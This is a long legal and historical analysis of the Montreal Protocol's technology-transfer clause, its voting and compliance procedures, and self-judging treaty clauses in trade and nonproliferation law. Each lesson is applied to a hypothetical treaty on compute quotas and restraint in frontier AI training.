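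Eighteen developing countries, including China, met in New Delhi in April 1990 at India's invitation. The chairman's summary described their implementation of the Protocol as "contingent" on unrestricted, non-commercial access to substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. India also proposed that it and China consult before either joined, and the two governments stayed in close touch until the London conference. There, India, China and Malaysia again insisted on making their obligations depend on technology transfer.

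The industrial governments replied that they could not force private companies to give up their technology, and that a conditional obligation would create a legal loophole. The developing countries answered that if rich governments could plead constraints in delivering technology, poor ones should be able to plead constraints in phasing out CFCs. The final text reflects this exchange in that Article 10A requires the governments that owe technology to take every practicable step, and Article 5, paragraph 6 requires a country that reports failure to have taken all practicable steps itself.

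By 28 June, the day before the conference ended, most of the procedure was in place. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, circulated UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), in which paragraphs 6, 7 and 9 were close to their final form. The remaining bracketed wording was in paragraph 5, where negotiators had to choose between "fulfillment of" the obligations and "capability to fulfill" them, and between "be subject to" and "depend upon".

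The wording most favorable to developing countries would have made fulfillment of their obligations "subject to" the transfer of money and technology. Lawyers use "subject to" for a condition, so a country that did not receive them could have argued that it had no duty to comply. The weakest wording would have said that a country's capability "depends upon" the transfer, which might describe only a practical need and not a legal condition.

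The final text has elements of both. It reads "depend upon", as the industrial countries wanted, but applies these words to implementing the obligations as well as to developing capacity. Gallagher's summary of the clause mentions only capacity, but the reference to implementation gives a developing country its best argument that paragraph 5 goes beyond an observation about resources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating*, negotiators settled the dispute with "somewhat vague language".

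The draft of 28 June referred notices to the "next regular Meeting", but the final text refers them to the "next Meeting". An extraordinary Meeting could therefore consider an urgent notice, though this might also end the standstill earlier.

### What the compromise cost the developing countries

The March wording would have required a developing country only to point to the missing transfer. The final wording requires it to claim that it tried to comply but is unable to because it did not get the help. A Meeting of the Parties then judges that claim, and the industrial countries have a blocking vote. The promise of technology had also become weaker, because governments had to take practicable steps rather than deliver the technology, which made it easier for them to defend themselves. Gallagher wrote that Article 10A fell "far short of an unequivocal guarantee".

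The industrial countries had good reason to resist an automatic condition, because it could have let each of the roughly 130 countries eligible for the special terms decide when its own duties applied. In exchange for giving up the condition, the developing countries got a protection that each can start by its own declaration and an equal part in the decision that follows.

Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, told a newspaper that the developed countries had accepted all of India's conditions. India understood the clause to mean that, if the technology did not arrive, it "did not have to stop making CFCs", a reading that Gallagher calls liberal. Rajan's more careful judgment is that the developing countries failed to obtain guarantees of technology but did link their obligations to the help they received. The compromise was enough to bring in the two largest holdouts. China joined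 in June 1991 and India ratified in June 1992.

### Who can block a decision

Under paragraph 9, the parties decide on these notices by the procedure in Article 10. Article 10(9) requires them to seek consensus first. If they exhaust all efforts and still disagree, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. That two-thirds must include a majority of the Article 5 parties present and voting and a majority of the others.

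This double majority replaced a rule that favored large consumers. Under the 1987 text, tightening the controls required the support of two-thirds of the parties, and those in favor had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. India objected, and the March 1990 draft contained two alternatives. One also required the support of two-thirds of the developing countries, and the other dropped the consumption test. In London the parties adopted the double majority both for changing the controls and for running the Fund. The United States argued that the main donors should have more votes on the Fund's money, but the other states rejected this.

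The Protocol has nearly 200 parties, roughly 150 of them Article 5 parties and 50 not. The table applies the rule to those round figures and to the invented AI treaty, assuming that every party votes.

| | Montreal Protocol (150 developing, 50 others) | Invented treaty (40 restrained, 5 leading) |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes needed | 134 of 200 | 30 of 45 |
| Votes needed from the developing or restrained group | 76 | 21 |
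| Votes needed from the other group | 26 | 3 |
| Fewest developing or restrained states that can block | 67 | 16 |
| Fewest of the others that can block | 25 | 3 |

As membership grew, the requirement for a separate majority in each group became mainly a safeguard for the industrial countries, which are the donors. If 67 developing countries vote no, the motion already fails the two-thirds test, so their group majority gives them no extra protection. It makes a difference only when the other group casts at least half as many votes as they do, as in 1990, when few developing countries had joined. The industrial countries need their group majority because 150 developing countries could otherwise reach two-thirds without them.

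Because the rule counts only parties present and voting, the number needed to block a decision can fall further. If only 20 industrial countries vote, ten can block it. The text does not specify what happens if no industrial countries vote, or who may declare that efforts at consensus are exhausted. A chair who does not want a vote can keep the talks going, and a party that expects to lose can ask for more time.

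In the invented treaty, three leading states could block any decision in favor of the 40, and sixteen restrained states could block a decision against a country that had complained. The outcome may therefore depend on what happens when no decision passes.

### If the Meeting decides nothing

The Meeting "shall" decide on appropriate action, but the clause has no fallback if the Meeting does not decide. Notice does not lift the notifying country's phase-out duties, which only a decision of the parties could change.

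The standstill probably ends with the Meeting that considers the notice, unless that Meeting votes to extend it. Paragraph 7 could also mean that the standstill lasts until some Meeting actually takes the decision, because it refers to the Meeting at which the action "is to be decided". But the paragraph provides for a further period only "if the Meeting of the Parties so decides", and a standstill that continued through every deadlock would leave little need for that vote. If the standstill does end with the Meeting that considers the notice, the same industrial countries that can block relief can also block an extension.

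If the Meeting deadlocks, the notifying country could notify again the next day and claim a new standstill until the following Meeting, because paragraph 6 allows a notice "at any time" and does not limit a country to one. Other parties would call repeated notices on unchanged facts an abuse, and they might be right, but the clause gives them no way to dismiss such a notice early.

A party could also leave the treaty under Article 19, on one year's notice, once four years had passed since it assumed the first CFC limits. But the treaty's trade rules were designed to discourage withdrawal. The London amendment required parties to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from states outside the Protocol and, from 1993, to ban exports of most of them to those states. A country that withdrew because it had not received help would have lost a lawful source of the chemicals it still needed.

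Under what Hovi and Sprinz call the reversion rule, the obligations stay in force and the temporary protection ends if the parties do not agree. This favors the donors, who owe the money, because they can avoid an adverse finding just by preventing agreement.

### A shield without a right to suspend

The clause does not expressly allow a country to stop performing. A developing country that keeps producing CFCs beyond its limit after giving notice is still exceeding the limit, but for the time being the others cannot start the non-compliance procedure over it. Gallagher writes that the procedures do not apply where the failure arises from ineffective help, and mentions no time limit. That account goes further than the text. Under the text, the country is protected because it gave notice, whether or not its claim is sound, and only until the Meeting unless the parties extend the protection.

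India could have defended its broader reading by arguing that, because paragraph 5 makes implementation depend on help, a country that received none had no duty to implement. But the negotiators had considered the wording "be subject to" and did not adopt it, and they added a procedure in which the parties decide on the consequences. Both points count against an automatic release. A country might also invoke the general right to suspend a treaty for material breach, which Article 5 does not expressly exclude. The donors would reply that Article 5 already provides a specific procedure for this complaint.

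The word "unable" would cause more difficulty in an AI treaty than it did in the Montreal Protocol. A country needs money and equipment to replace CFCs in its factories, so missing help can make compliance impossible. Refraining from training a large AI model requires no such help. A restrained state that received only half its computing quota could still hold back, but would have lost its reason to. If the treaty copied paragraph 6, that state's notice would fail, except perhaps for duties such as inspecting data centres, which do require trained staff and equipment. Drafters would have to replace inability with a test based on what the leading states delivered.

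The standstill would also need rethinking. A country that exceeds its CFC limit for a year adds a modest amount to the worldwide stock, but a state could use a year without enforcement to train a dangerous model. Barnett's argument that others cannot verify the model's deletion would then apply, and a Meeting that later rejected the complaint could not undo the result. A safer version could protect a complaining state from penalties for some breaches, such as withheld reports, while keeping the training limit enforceable.

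### The ordinary way to report one's own failure

Any party, rich or poor, can also report its own non-compliance under the general procedure in UNEP's *Annex IV*. A party that cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts" may write to the secretariat and explain the circumstances. It does not have to blame the Fund or the industrial countries.

The report goes first to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which the Meeting elects for two years based on fair geographical distribution. The committee normally meets twice a year. It may ask for more information and, if the country concerned invites it, gather information on that country's territory. It also exchanges information with the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund. It looks for an amicable solution and reports to the Meeting, which may then call for steps towards compliance, including help for the country.

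This procedure includes an examination of the facts, which Article 5(6) does not mention. But it provides no standstill, and the country presents the problem as its own failure. That may be a reasonable trade for a government that mostly needs money for a new factory line. A country that wants the parties to find that the donors fell short has to use Article 5(6). A country may be able to use both routes, because paragraph 7 stops others from invoking the procedure "against" the notifying party but does not stop that party from using it.

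The ordinary procedure also bars a party involved in a matter from helping to draft or adopt the committee's recommendations on it, even if that party sits on the committee. The Meeting has no such exclusion in this procedure or under Article 5(6), so donors may vote on whether their own help was adequate. The exclusion works when a case concerns one country's CFC figures, because most other parties have no direct stake. Extending it to the Meeting would not be simple, because a developing country's complaint about the Fund as a whole arguably involves every donor and every country that hopes to receive more. In the invented treaty, excluding the interested parties from a dispute over the computing quota could leave nobody to decide it.

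## What has the Montreal clause done in practice?

It is unclear whether any developing country has ever sent a notice under Article 5(6). Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, judged the clause to be developing countries' best option if donors failed to pay into the Multilateral Fund. She names no country that had used it, although she describes disputes over money in which it might have helped. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because she was a law student comparing legal options and wrote in 1999, the year developing countries' first CFC limits took effect. The secretariat must forward any notice to every party and the next Meeting must consider it, so a search of the Meetings' reports since 1999 should show whether a later notice was sent.

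There is more evidence about what happened when donors fell behind.

### The arrears of the early 1990s

Donors had pledged $393 million to the Fund for 1991 to 1994. By October 1994 it had received $216 million, or 55%, and had paid out only $25 million. Officials blamed late contributions and administrative problems in approving projects, but Duval reports suspicions that the donors were not committed. The donors cannot have been the only cause of the low spending, since the Fund still held $191 million. The Executive Committee, which controls spending, has seven members each from developing and industrial countries.

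That October, India threatened to leave the Protocol unless the developed countries honored their commitments to the Fund. Under the Protocol's withdrawal rules, India could not have left before the middle of 1997.

China's complaint in 1996 was closer to what Article 5(6) describes. Its environmental agency was preparing a strategy to phase out ozone-depleting substances, while state planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. The government put the cost of replacing CFCs in refrigerator production at $260 million, and said that without more money and technology it could not meet its commitments. This is nearly the claim that the clause requires, but Duval describes it as a public statement and does not mention a notice to the secretariat. At the Meetings of 1995, 1996 and 1997, other developing countries also said that their phase-out depended on the donors'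 payments.

None of these governments yet had a CFC limit to meet. Developing countries had a ten-year delay, until 1999, during which they could even increase their consumption. To use the clause in 1994, India would have had to give notice that it could not meet a duty still five years away. The standstill would then have protected it from a procedure that nobody had grounds to start over its CFC use. India therefore had little reason to use the clause when the Fund was shortest of money.

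### What the pressure achieved

Payments improved, and Duval, citing the report of the 1996 Meeting, puts the share of contributions paid for 1991 to 1995 at around 88%. Much of the gap in 1994 was therefore money that donors paid late. India's threat may have hurried them, but better administration may have too, and Duval's figures do not show which donors paid or when.

The Fund's budgets are weaker evidence that threats worked. According to Duval, the parties set the 1994–1996 budget at $500 million in 1992, two years before India's threat. In 1996 they set the next one at $540 million, 8% more. China's estimate for refrigerators alone was nearly half of that sum.

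Developing countries got better terms when the industrial countries wanted something new from them. In 1997 the parties agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a cheap fumigant that farmers use against insects, weeds and soil diseases. Developing countries accounted for 18% of its use and had no single substitute that worked for every crop and soil. Industrial countries had to phase it out by 2005, while developing countries had to freeze their use in 2002, cut it by 20% in 2005 and end it by 2015. The industrial countries also promised $25 million a year for work on alternatives.

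The developing countries had leverage in those negotiations, even though arrears were not the main subject, because the double majority let them block any faster schedule. The restrained states in the invented AI treaty would have this kind of leverage only if the leading states kept seeking tighter limits. If the treaty fixed the training limit permanently, the 40 would lose their main source of leverage when they signed.

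### Do the donors owe the money?

The United States has argued that contributions to the Fund are not a legal obligation. When the parties met in Copenhagen in 1992, they considered an "indicative list" of situations that would count as non-compliance, including failure to pay. They did not adopt it, largely because they disagreed about whether contributions were legally binding.

Duval thinks that the industrial countries' contributions to the Fund are mandatory. The London amendment provides that the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from parties outside the developing-country group, and the next sentence provides that contributions by other parties "shall be encouraged". If the industrial countries' payments were voluntary too, the difference in wording would be hard to explain. Duval adds that the industrial countries accepted the UN scale of assessments, which sets each government's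 share, and let the Meeting and the Executive Committee control the budget. They accepted these terms in a binding treaty, whereas many other agreements leave financial terms out of the treaty itself. At the 1995 Meeting, several representatives said that a country that deliberately withheld its contribution should face the non-compliance procedure.

The United States could reply that the sentence identifies who finances the Fund without obliging any government to pay a fixed sum by a fixed date. The UN scale weakens this reply, because it divides an agreed total into a share for each donor. Duval has the better reading of the text, but the parties did not adopt the list, which shows that they had not accepted that reading.

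This dispute makes Article 5(6) more useful than an ordinary complaint against a donor, because a notice under it need not accuse anyone of a breach. The invented treaty could avoid the dispute by stating how many hours of computing each leading state must deliver each quarter.

### The developing countries' options

Duval dismisses withdrawal as a response because it is slow and brings trade bans. Refusing to ratify new amendments does not help either, because the Meeting can use adjustments to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and adjustments bind even the parties that voted against them.

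She has more hope for a coalition of developing countries, which could block new limits and threaten to name late payers at the Meetings. Several commentators she cites found that such exposure had worked because most governments care about their reputations.

A formal complaint against a donor looks less promising. The donor would deny owing the money, and the Implementation Committee could only make recommendations to the Meeting. Stronger measures would need votes from the industrial countries, and Duval expects them to oppose anything that implies liability.

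She prefers the remaining option, Article 5(6), because it keeps a country inside the treaty, shields it from penalties and forces the other parties to discuss the money. But she reads it generously and would let it cover a country that cannot give up methyl bromide because no affordable alternative exists. If donors had paid in full and nobody had yet invented a substitute, the donors could fairly say that inadequate help did not cause the failure.

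As a last resort, Duval turns to the general law of treaties. She argues that failure to pay would be a material breach, and that losing the promised help would be a fundamental change of circumstances, a separate ground for leaving a treaty. She concedes that a material breach would let a developing country suspend the Protocol only towards the defaulting donor. The 40 restrained states would face the same limit.

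### How the Implementation Committee treated countries in difficulty

*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) covers the Implementation Committee's work up to December 1995. Victor found that the Committee tried to help countries return to compliance and avoided assigning blame. Most of its early cases concerned missing data. It invited 16 countries that had persistently failed to report data to explain why. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned supplied figures at the meeting or shortly before it.

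Victor saw direct results only where a country could comply fairly easily, and thought the Fund's money for collecting data had done more than the Committee's questions. Some parties that doubted their own ability to comply had been reluctant to create a tougher procedure.

The Committee also helped make Fund money conditional on a developing country reporting its initial data. By the end of 1995, only Mauritania had been threatened with losing its money, and the threat produced almost immediate results. Yet the parties had not even agreed that a donor's failure to pay was non-compliance. The invented treaty could easily end up with the same imbalance, since the leading states would control the computing supply and could cut it off without a vote.

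In 1995 the Committee received its first formal submissions, from Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, all of which expected to miss their limits. These formerly communist countries did not count as developing, so they could not receive Fund money or use Article 5(6). The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to finance the costly projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine if the Committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The Committee would then regularly review each country's progress.

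It has kept to a similar approach in at least one recent case. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Israel reported itself in 2025 for using 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, an intermediate generation of coolants, against a limit of 1.6 tonnes. Both figures weight the chemicals by how much ozone they destroy. The Committee noted that Israel was working on a plan and had not had enough time to submit it.

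These cases do not show how the Committee treats a developing country that misses a limit and blames late funding. Victor's study ends before developing countries had CFC limits to miss. If the Committee followed its habits, it would probably ask such a country for a plan and perhaps recommend help, without deciding whether the donors were at fault. That would suit a government that mainly wanted time, but not one that wanted a finding against the donors.

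### The money in 2026

In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is unspent money carried over. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the total for 2024 to 2026 as a record $965 million, so the new total is 28% lower. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The agreed total is 57% of the low estimate and 41% of the high one.

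The Secretariat describes the result as "continued and adequate support". EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language news site, reports that many delegates said the sum did not fully reflect what countries would need over the three years. The size of the carryover suggests that slow spending is again part of the problem, as it was in 1994. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already pressed the Executive Committee to spend more, arguing in a briefing that the Fund "still has plenty of budget left" for the years to 2026 (EIA, 2025).

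The Secretariat's account of the Kigali meeting omits the amount of arrears and what the United States paid in 2025 and 2026, so one cannot tell whether donors now pay more promptly than they did in 1994. A low replenishment is also a different problem from an unpaid one. If a developing country complained under Article 5(6) that $695 million was inadequate, the complaint would go to the Meeting that had just approved the sum, and the donors would point out that the developing countries had agreed to it. The country could answer that accepting the most it could get does not make the amount sufficient, and the objections that delegates put on record in Kigali strengthen that answer.

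The five leading states in the invented treaty could use the same method. If the parties renegotiated the computing quota every three years, these states could lawfully reduce it at each renewal and never miss a delivery. A fixed quota or a guaranteed minimum would prevent this.

### Why the clause has left so little trace

One explanation for the lack of known notices is that the Fund mostly paid. The 88% figure fits this, as does the parties' phase-out of 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But the 88% figure covers only the years before developing countries had CFC limits. Payments mattered most after 1999, when late money could have caused a country to miss a target.

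The clause may also have been unnecessary because the ordinary procedure was lenient. Victor's account of the Committee supports this explanation, since a country that expects the Committee to be patient has little need for a standstill. The five submissions of 1995 are not evidence for it, because those countries had no access to Article 5(6) and so did not choose between the two routes. Better evidence would be a developing country that blamed late funding after 1999 and still reported itself under the ordinary procedure.

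The voting rule may also have deterred countries from using the clause, because the industrial countries can block any decision against themselves. The parties seem never to have voted. The Ozone Secretariat's record of a July 2026 working-group meeting includes a warning that a vote on the Implementation Committee's membership would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history. A complaining country would thus probably have had to persuade even the most reluctant donor. But the voting rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the standstill begins without a vote. A country that feared penalties would have gained several months by giving notice, even if it expected to lose at the Meeting. Without that fear, it had no reason to give notice, so the voting rule and the lenient procedure probably together discouraged countries from doing so.

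The clause could also have worked as a threat that nobody needed to carry out. China's 1996 statement and the repeated claims that the phase-out depended on payment both echo paragraph 5. However, India threatened to withdraw, which it could have done without the clause, and Duval reports no donor paying because it feared a notice. Showing that the clause itself mattered would require donor governments' records or a clear link between particular threats and particular payments.

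No country is known to have used the clause in the early 1990s, and the best explanation is that the CFC limits started later. Since 1999, prompt payment, a lenient procedure or an effective threat could each explain why countries have not used it, and the evidence is not enough to tell which. It is evidence only against the idea that the voting rule alone deterred them.

An AI treaty would probably not have a ten-year delay, since its purpose would be to keep the restrained states from building frontier AI. The 40 would be holding back from the first day, so if a delivery were missed in the second year, they could respond immediately by ending their restraint. During the Montreal Protocol's worst known funding shortage, by contrast, the countries complaining about it were still allowed to use more CFCs.

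## What happens when a state judges its own right to suspend?

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country can start the procedure alone, but the Meeting of the Parties decides what follows. Other treaties let the state that wants to stop performing decide for itself, through a self-judging clause that makes a right depend on what that state believes. Most such clauses protect national security. International courts have ruled on only a few of them, and those rulings depended on small differences in wording.

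### How the wording moves the decision

A 1986 convention between France and Djibouti on help in criminal cases has an objective clause and a self-judging clause in the same article. Either state could refuse a request if the alleged offence was not a crime in both countries, which anyone can check by reading the two criminal codes. Either could also refuse "if the requested state considers" that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, its security or other essential interests, which leaves the assessment to the refusing government. Schill and Briese (2009) use the pair to illustrate the difference in *If the State Considers*. They argue that a clause should not be presumed self-judging, because states that sign a treaty normally mean to bind themselves. To make a clause self-judging, drafters have to include words such as "considers", "determines" or "in the state's opinion".

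Under the NPT, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law-review note, quotes the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets this type of clause for itself but thought it must still decide in good faith.

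Many clauses are only partly self-judging. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The clause then lists the kinds of action it covers, including action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether a state may also decide for itself that its action is on the list.

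Some drafters go further and bar review. A footnote to the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that, if a state invokes the security exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

The drafters of the invented AI treaty could use any of these forms. The table gives five versions of a clause that would let a restrained state suspend its restraint.

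| The restrained state may suspend... | What the state decides | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| if deliveries fall below 80% of the quota | Nothing | The amount delivered |
| if suspension is necessary to answer a shortfall | Nothing | The shortfall and the need to suspend |
| if deliveries fall below 80% and it considers suspension necessary | The need to suspend | The amount delivered, and good faith about the need |
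| if it considers that the leading states have failed to perform | Whether they failed, and how badly | Good faith |
| if it considers that they have failed, and any tribunal shall find that this clause applies | Everything | Whether the state invoked the clause |

### What the courts have checked

In May 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, which challenged it under the GATT and a 1956 friendship treaty. The friendship treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice noted that this treaty, unlike the GATT, did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". The Court therefore decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary. It held that the embargo was not, because Washington had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years and the Court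 saw no evidence that they had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985.

Nicaragua also complained under the GATT. The United States argued that a panel could not examine its use of the security exception, and the GATT members set up a panel with no authority to judge whether that use was valid or what motivated it. As Schill and Briese recount, the panel asked in its report how the members could prevent excessive use of the exception without such review. The result differed partly because of the wording and partly because GATT members at that time set up panels by consensus, which let the United States insist on a narrow mandate.

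After its economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina argued before several arbitration tribunals that an investment treaty allowing "necessary" measures implicitly let it judge for itself which measures were necessary. The tribunals rejected this, and one reasoned that states that want this power say so expressly. A restrained state that relies on a general right to protect its interests should expect a tribunal to reject the same argument.

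The International Court of Justice first applied an expressly self-judging treaty clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). A French judge, Bernard Borrel, had died in Djibouti in 1995 while working for its justice ministry. Djibouti's investigators concluded that he had killed himself, but a French inquiry implicated senior Djiboutian officials. In 2004 Djibouti asked for the French file. The investigating judge in Paris refused because the file contained declassified defence documents and because she thought Djibouti was seeking evidence for another case.

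France argued that it alone could decide what would harm its essential interests. Djibouti replied that this would let either state ignore the convention. The Court held that the clause gave France "very considerable discretion" but that France still had to use it in good faith. The Court accepted France's refusal because the concern about defence documents fell within the clause, without asking whether this was the judge's real reason or whether France could have sent the rest of the file.

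Judge Keith asked both questions in a separate declaration. He thought that a state must use such a power for its purpose under the treaty, without improper motives or irrelevant considerations. The French defence ministry had not objected to sending part of the file, but the investigating judge had not considered doing so. He concluded that she had not yet made a lawful decision, although he accepted that Djibouti had waited too long to obtain a remedy on this point.

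France did lose on a procedural duty, because the convention required reasons for any refusal and France had not given them to Djibouti. The Court explained that giving reasons lets the refusing state show its good faith and lets the other state change its request. For drafters, a separate duty to give reasons may be more useful than the good-faith test, because a court can easily tell whether a state complied.

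### Security exceptions in trade

The GATT's members had avoided a ruling on their security exception for 70 years. In 1961 Ghana relied on it to boycott Portuguese goods over Portugal's presence in Angola, and claimed to be the sole judge of what its security required. In 1982 the European Community, Canada and Australia relied on it for sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands war. The members responded by deciding that states should report such measures as fully as possible, and that affected states "retain their full rights".

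The first ruling came in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed "sole discretion" and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party, argued that the panel had jurisdiction but no legal standard for deciding the question.

The panel rejected both positions. It held that it had to decide for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations and whether Russia had acted during that emergency. The fighting in eastern Ukraine and the sanctions that followed convinced it on both points. Russia could judge whether its measures were necessary, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains, but it had to do so in good faith. The panel took good faith to mean that the measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for the security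 interests Russia claimed.

Russia had described those interests only vaguely. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*, the panel found the description "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to armed conflict. A state further from war would have to be more specific. Russia won, and World Trade Organization (WTO) members adopted the panel's report.

The restrictions that passed the test may have had a commercial motive. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, analysed the trade that the restrictions affected and found "obvious economic motivations". This does not prove bad faith, since a government at odds with its neighbour can want both security and an advantage for its own producers. But a plausibility test does not require a panel to determine which motive was decisive.

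In 2020, Saudi Arabia's security claim in a dispute with Qatar partly failed the test. Saudi Arabia had cut diplomatic relations with Qatar, and the Qatari broadcaster beIN could not obtain Saudi lawyers to act against a pirate channel that was copying its programmes. Saudi authorities also declined to prosecute the pirate. The panel accepted that denying beIN lawyers was plausibly part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But prosecuting the pirate required no contact with any Qatari, so the security claim failed on that point.

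The American steel and aluminium cases failed at an earlier step. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey were among the countries that complained. The United States (2018) told WTO members that a panel could find only that the country had invoked the security exception. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States also claimed in its closing statements that it had acted in time of war or other emergency.

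In December 2022 the panels found no such emergency, so the security exception did not justify the tariffs (WTO 2022, the panel's conclusions on China's complaint). The panels did not need to decide whether the United States honestly considered the tariffs necessary, because the objective condition was missing. According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, an American trade official replied that the WTO "has no authority to second-guess" members' responses to security threats. The United States also appealed, which kept the report from being adopted because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since the end of 2019. Kobayashi (2024) calls this an "empty appeal" in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*.

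The *U.S. First Written Submission* (2019), filed in the Turkish case by the American trade office (USTR), argues that affected countries should instead bring a "non-violation" claim. In such a claim, a state complains that another state's action has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect, without alleging a breach. If it wins, the other state can keep the measure but should negotiate compensation. Adapted to the invented treaty, this would let a leading state withhold computing time on its own security judgment but require it to compensate the restrained states.

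### How states redrafted their clauses

Some governments responded to these rulings in their next treaties. After the *Nicaragua* judgment, the United States began adding the words "it considers" to its investment treaties, and other states adopted similar language. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) cites a UN database in which 148 investment agreements made since 2005 contain a self-judging clause.

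Review for good faith then became the obstacle for states that wanted to judge their own use of the exception. A tribunal in one of the Argentine cases remarked in 2006 that it would have reviewed even a self-judging clause for good faith, and that this would not have differed much from the full review it had carried out. The United States included the footnote that bars review in its agreements with Peru, Panama, Colombia and South Korea in 2006 and 2007. India reached the same result through annexes and exchanges of letters. Its 2018 investment treaty with Belarus makes a state's decision to invoke the security exception "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may rule on it. Other governments accepted review, and a few wrote into their treaties that a state may not use the exception arbitrarily.

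The redrafting matters for AI because some of the countries behind it are likely to be leading AI states. A government that would not let a trade panel examine steel tariffs is very unlikely to let one examine why it withheld advanced chips. If the invented treaty includes a security exception to the quota, the leading states will probably ask for the version in the last row of the table.

### What a good-faith reviewer could catch

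Schill and Briese want a more precise test of good faith than the one in *Djibouti v. France*. They borrow from how national courts review officials who have discretion. Courts in Britain, the United States, France and Germany check how an official reached a decision, but do not normally replace it with their own.

An international court would first identify which parts of a clause the state may judge for itself and review the rest in full. For the self-judged parts, it would ask whether the state investigated the facts properly, understood the law, followed the procedure, and relied on considerations that fit the treaty's purpose. The state would have to give reasons. Schill and Briese reject requiring the complaining side to prove bad faith, because the state that invoked the clause usually holds the evidence. They also reject a full proportionality test, because it would erase the difference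 between self-judging clauses and ordinary ones, but a manifestly unreasonable response could still be a sign of bad faith.

If the invented treaty has the fourth clause in the table, a restrained state may suspend when it considers that the leading states have failed to perform. A reviewer could catch a government that complained of missing computing time when usage logs showed it had received all of the time. A reviewer could also catch one that never asked the leading states for an explanation, or that gave no reasons. In the last two cases, the usual remedy would be to make the government decide again, and it might reach the same decision after correcting the procedure.

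Motive is harder to review. Suppose a government lost half its quota and complained properly, but had begun buying chips for a forbidden training run a year earlier. Under the approach in *Djibouti v. France*, its complaint falls within the clause, so it wins. Under Judge Keith's approach, the hidden purpose would count against it, but the reviewer would need purchase records or internal documents to show it. Schill and Briese themselves warn that the Court's approach can uphold a decision based on a reason that was not the real motive.

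A reviewer could do little about a government that honestly regards a 5% shortfall as serious, because the clause leaves that judgment to the state. Even if the reviewer disagreed, the government would not be in breach, unlike a state that misjudges a countermeasure.

The same test would apply to a leading state that withheld computing time because it considered this necessary for its security. If it suspected one restrained state of a secret training run but cut off all 40, the reviewer could ask how cutting off the other 39 served its security. The Saudi case suggests that this question can be decisive. But if the leading state said that its evidence was secret, the reviewer would have trouble testing the suspicion. Under the GATT, a state may withhold information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its security, so it can judge both whether the measure is necessary and whether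 to disclose the evidence for it.

Review also comes late. Djibouti waited more than three years for a ruling on the refusal, and the steel panels reported more than four and a half years after the tariffs began. A ruling that late can still end a tariff, but a forbidden model would have existed for years by then. Even so, a good-faith test could deter a government that cares about its reputation, and it would give the other parties an agreed basis for responding.

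### North Korea leaves the NPT

North Korea has twice invoked the NPT's "supreme interests" clause to announce its withdrawal. In March 1993 it gave notice, citing the IAEA's demand for access to two undeclared sites and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, and the Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

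In 1994 the two governments made a bargain much like the one in the invented treaty. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States would arrange two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea later denied this. The international consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries, and North Korea responded by restarting its plutonium facilities and expelling the inspectors.

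On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It blamed American hostility and the IAEA, which had just demanded that it readmit the inspectors.

The consortium had stopped the oil over the enrichment programme, and North Korea then ended its restraint over the oil, both without any neutral finding. North Korea's complaint about the deliveries had some basis. So did the American suspicion, since North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant in 2010, although that does not settle how far the work had gone by 2002.

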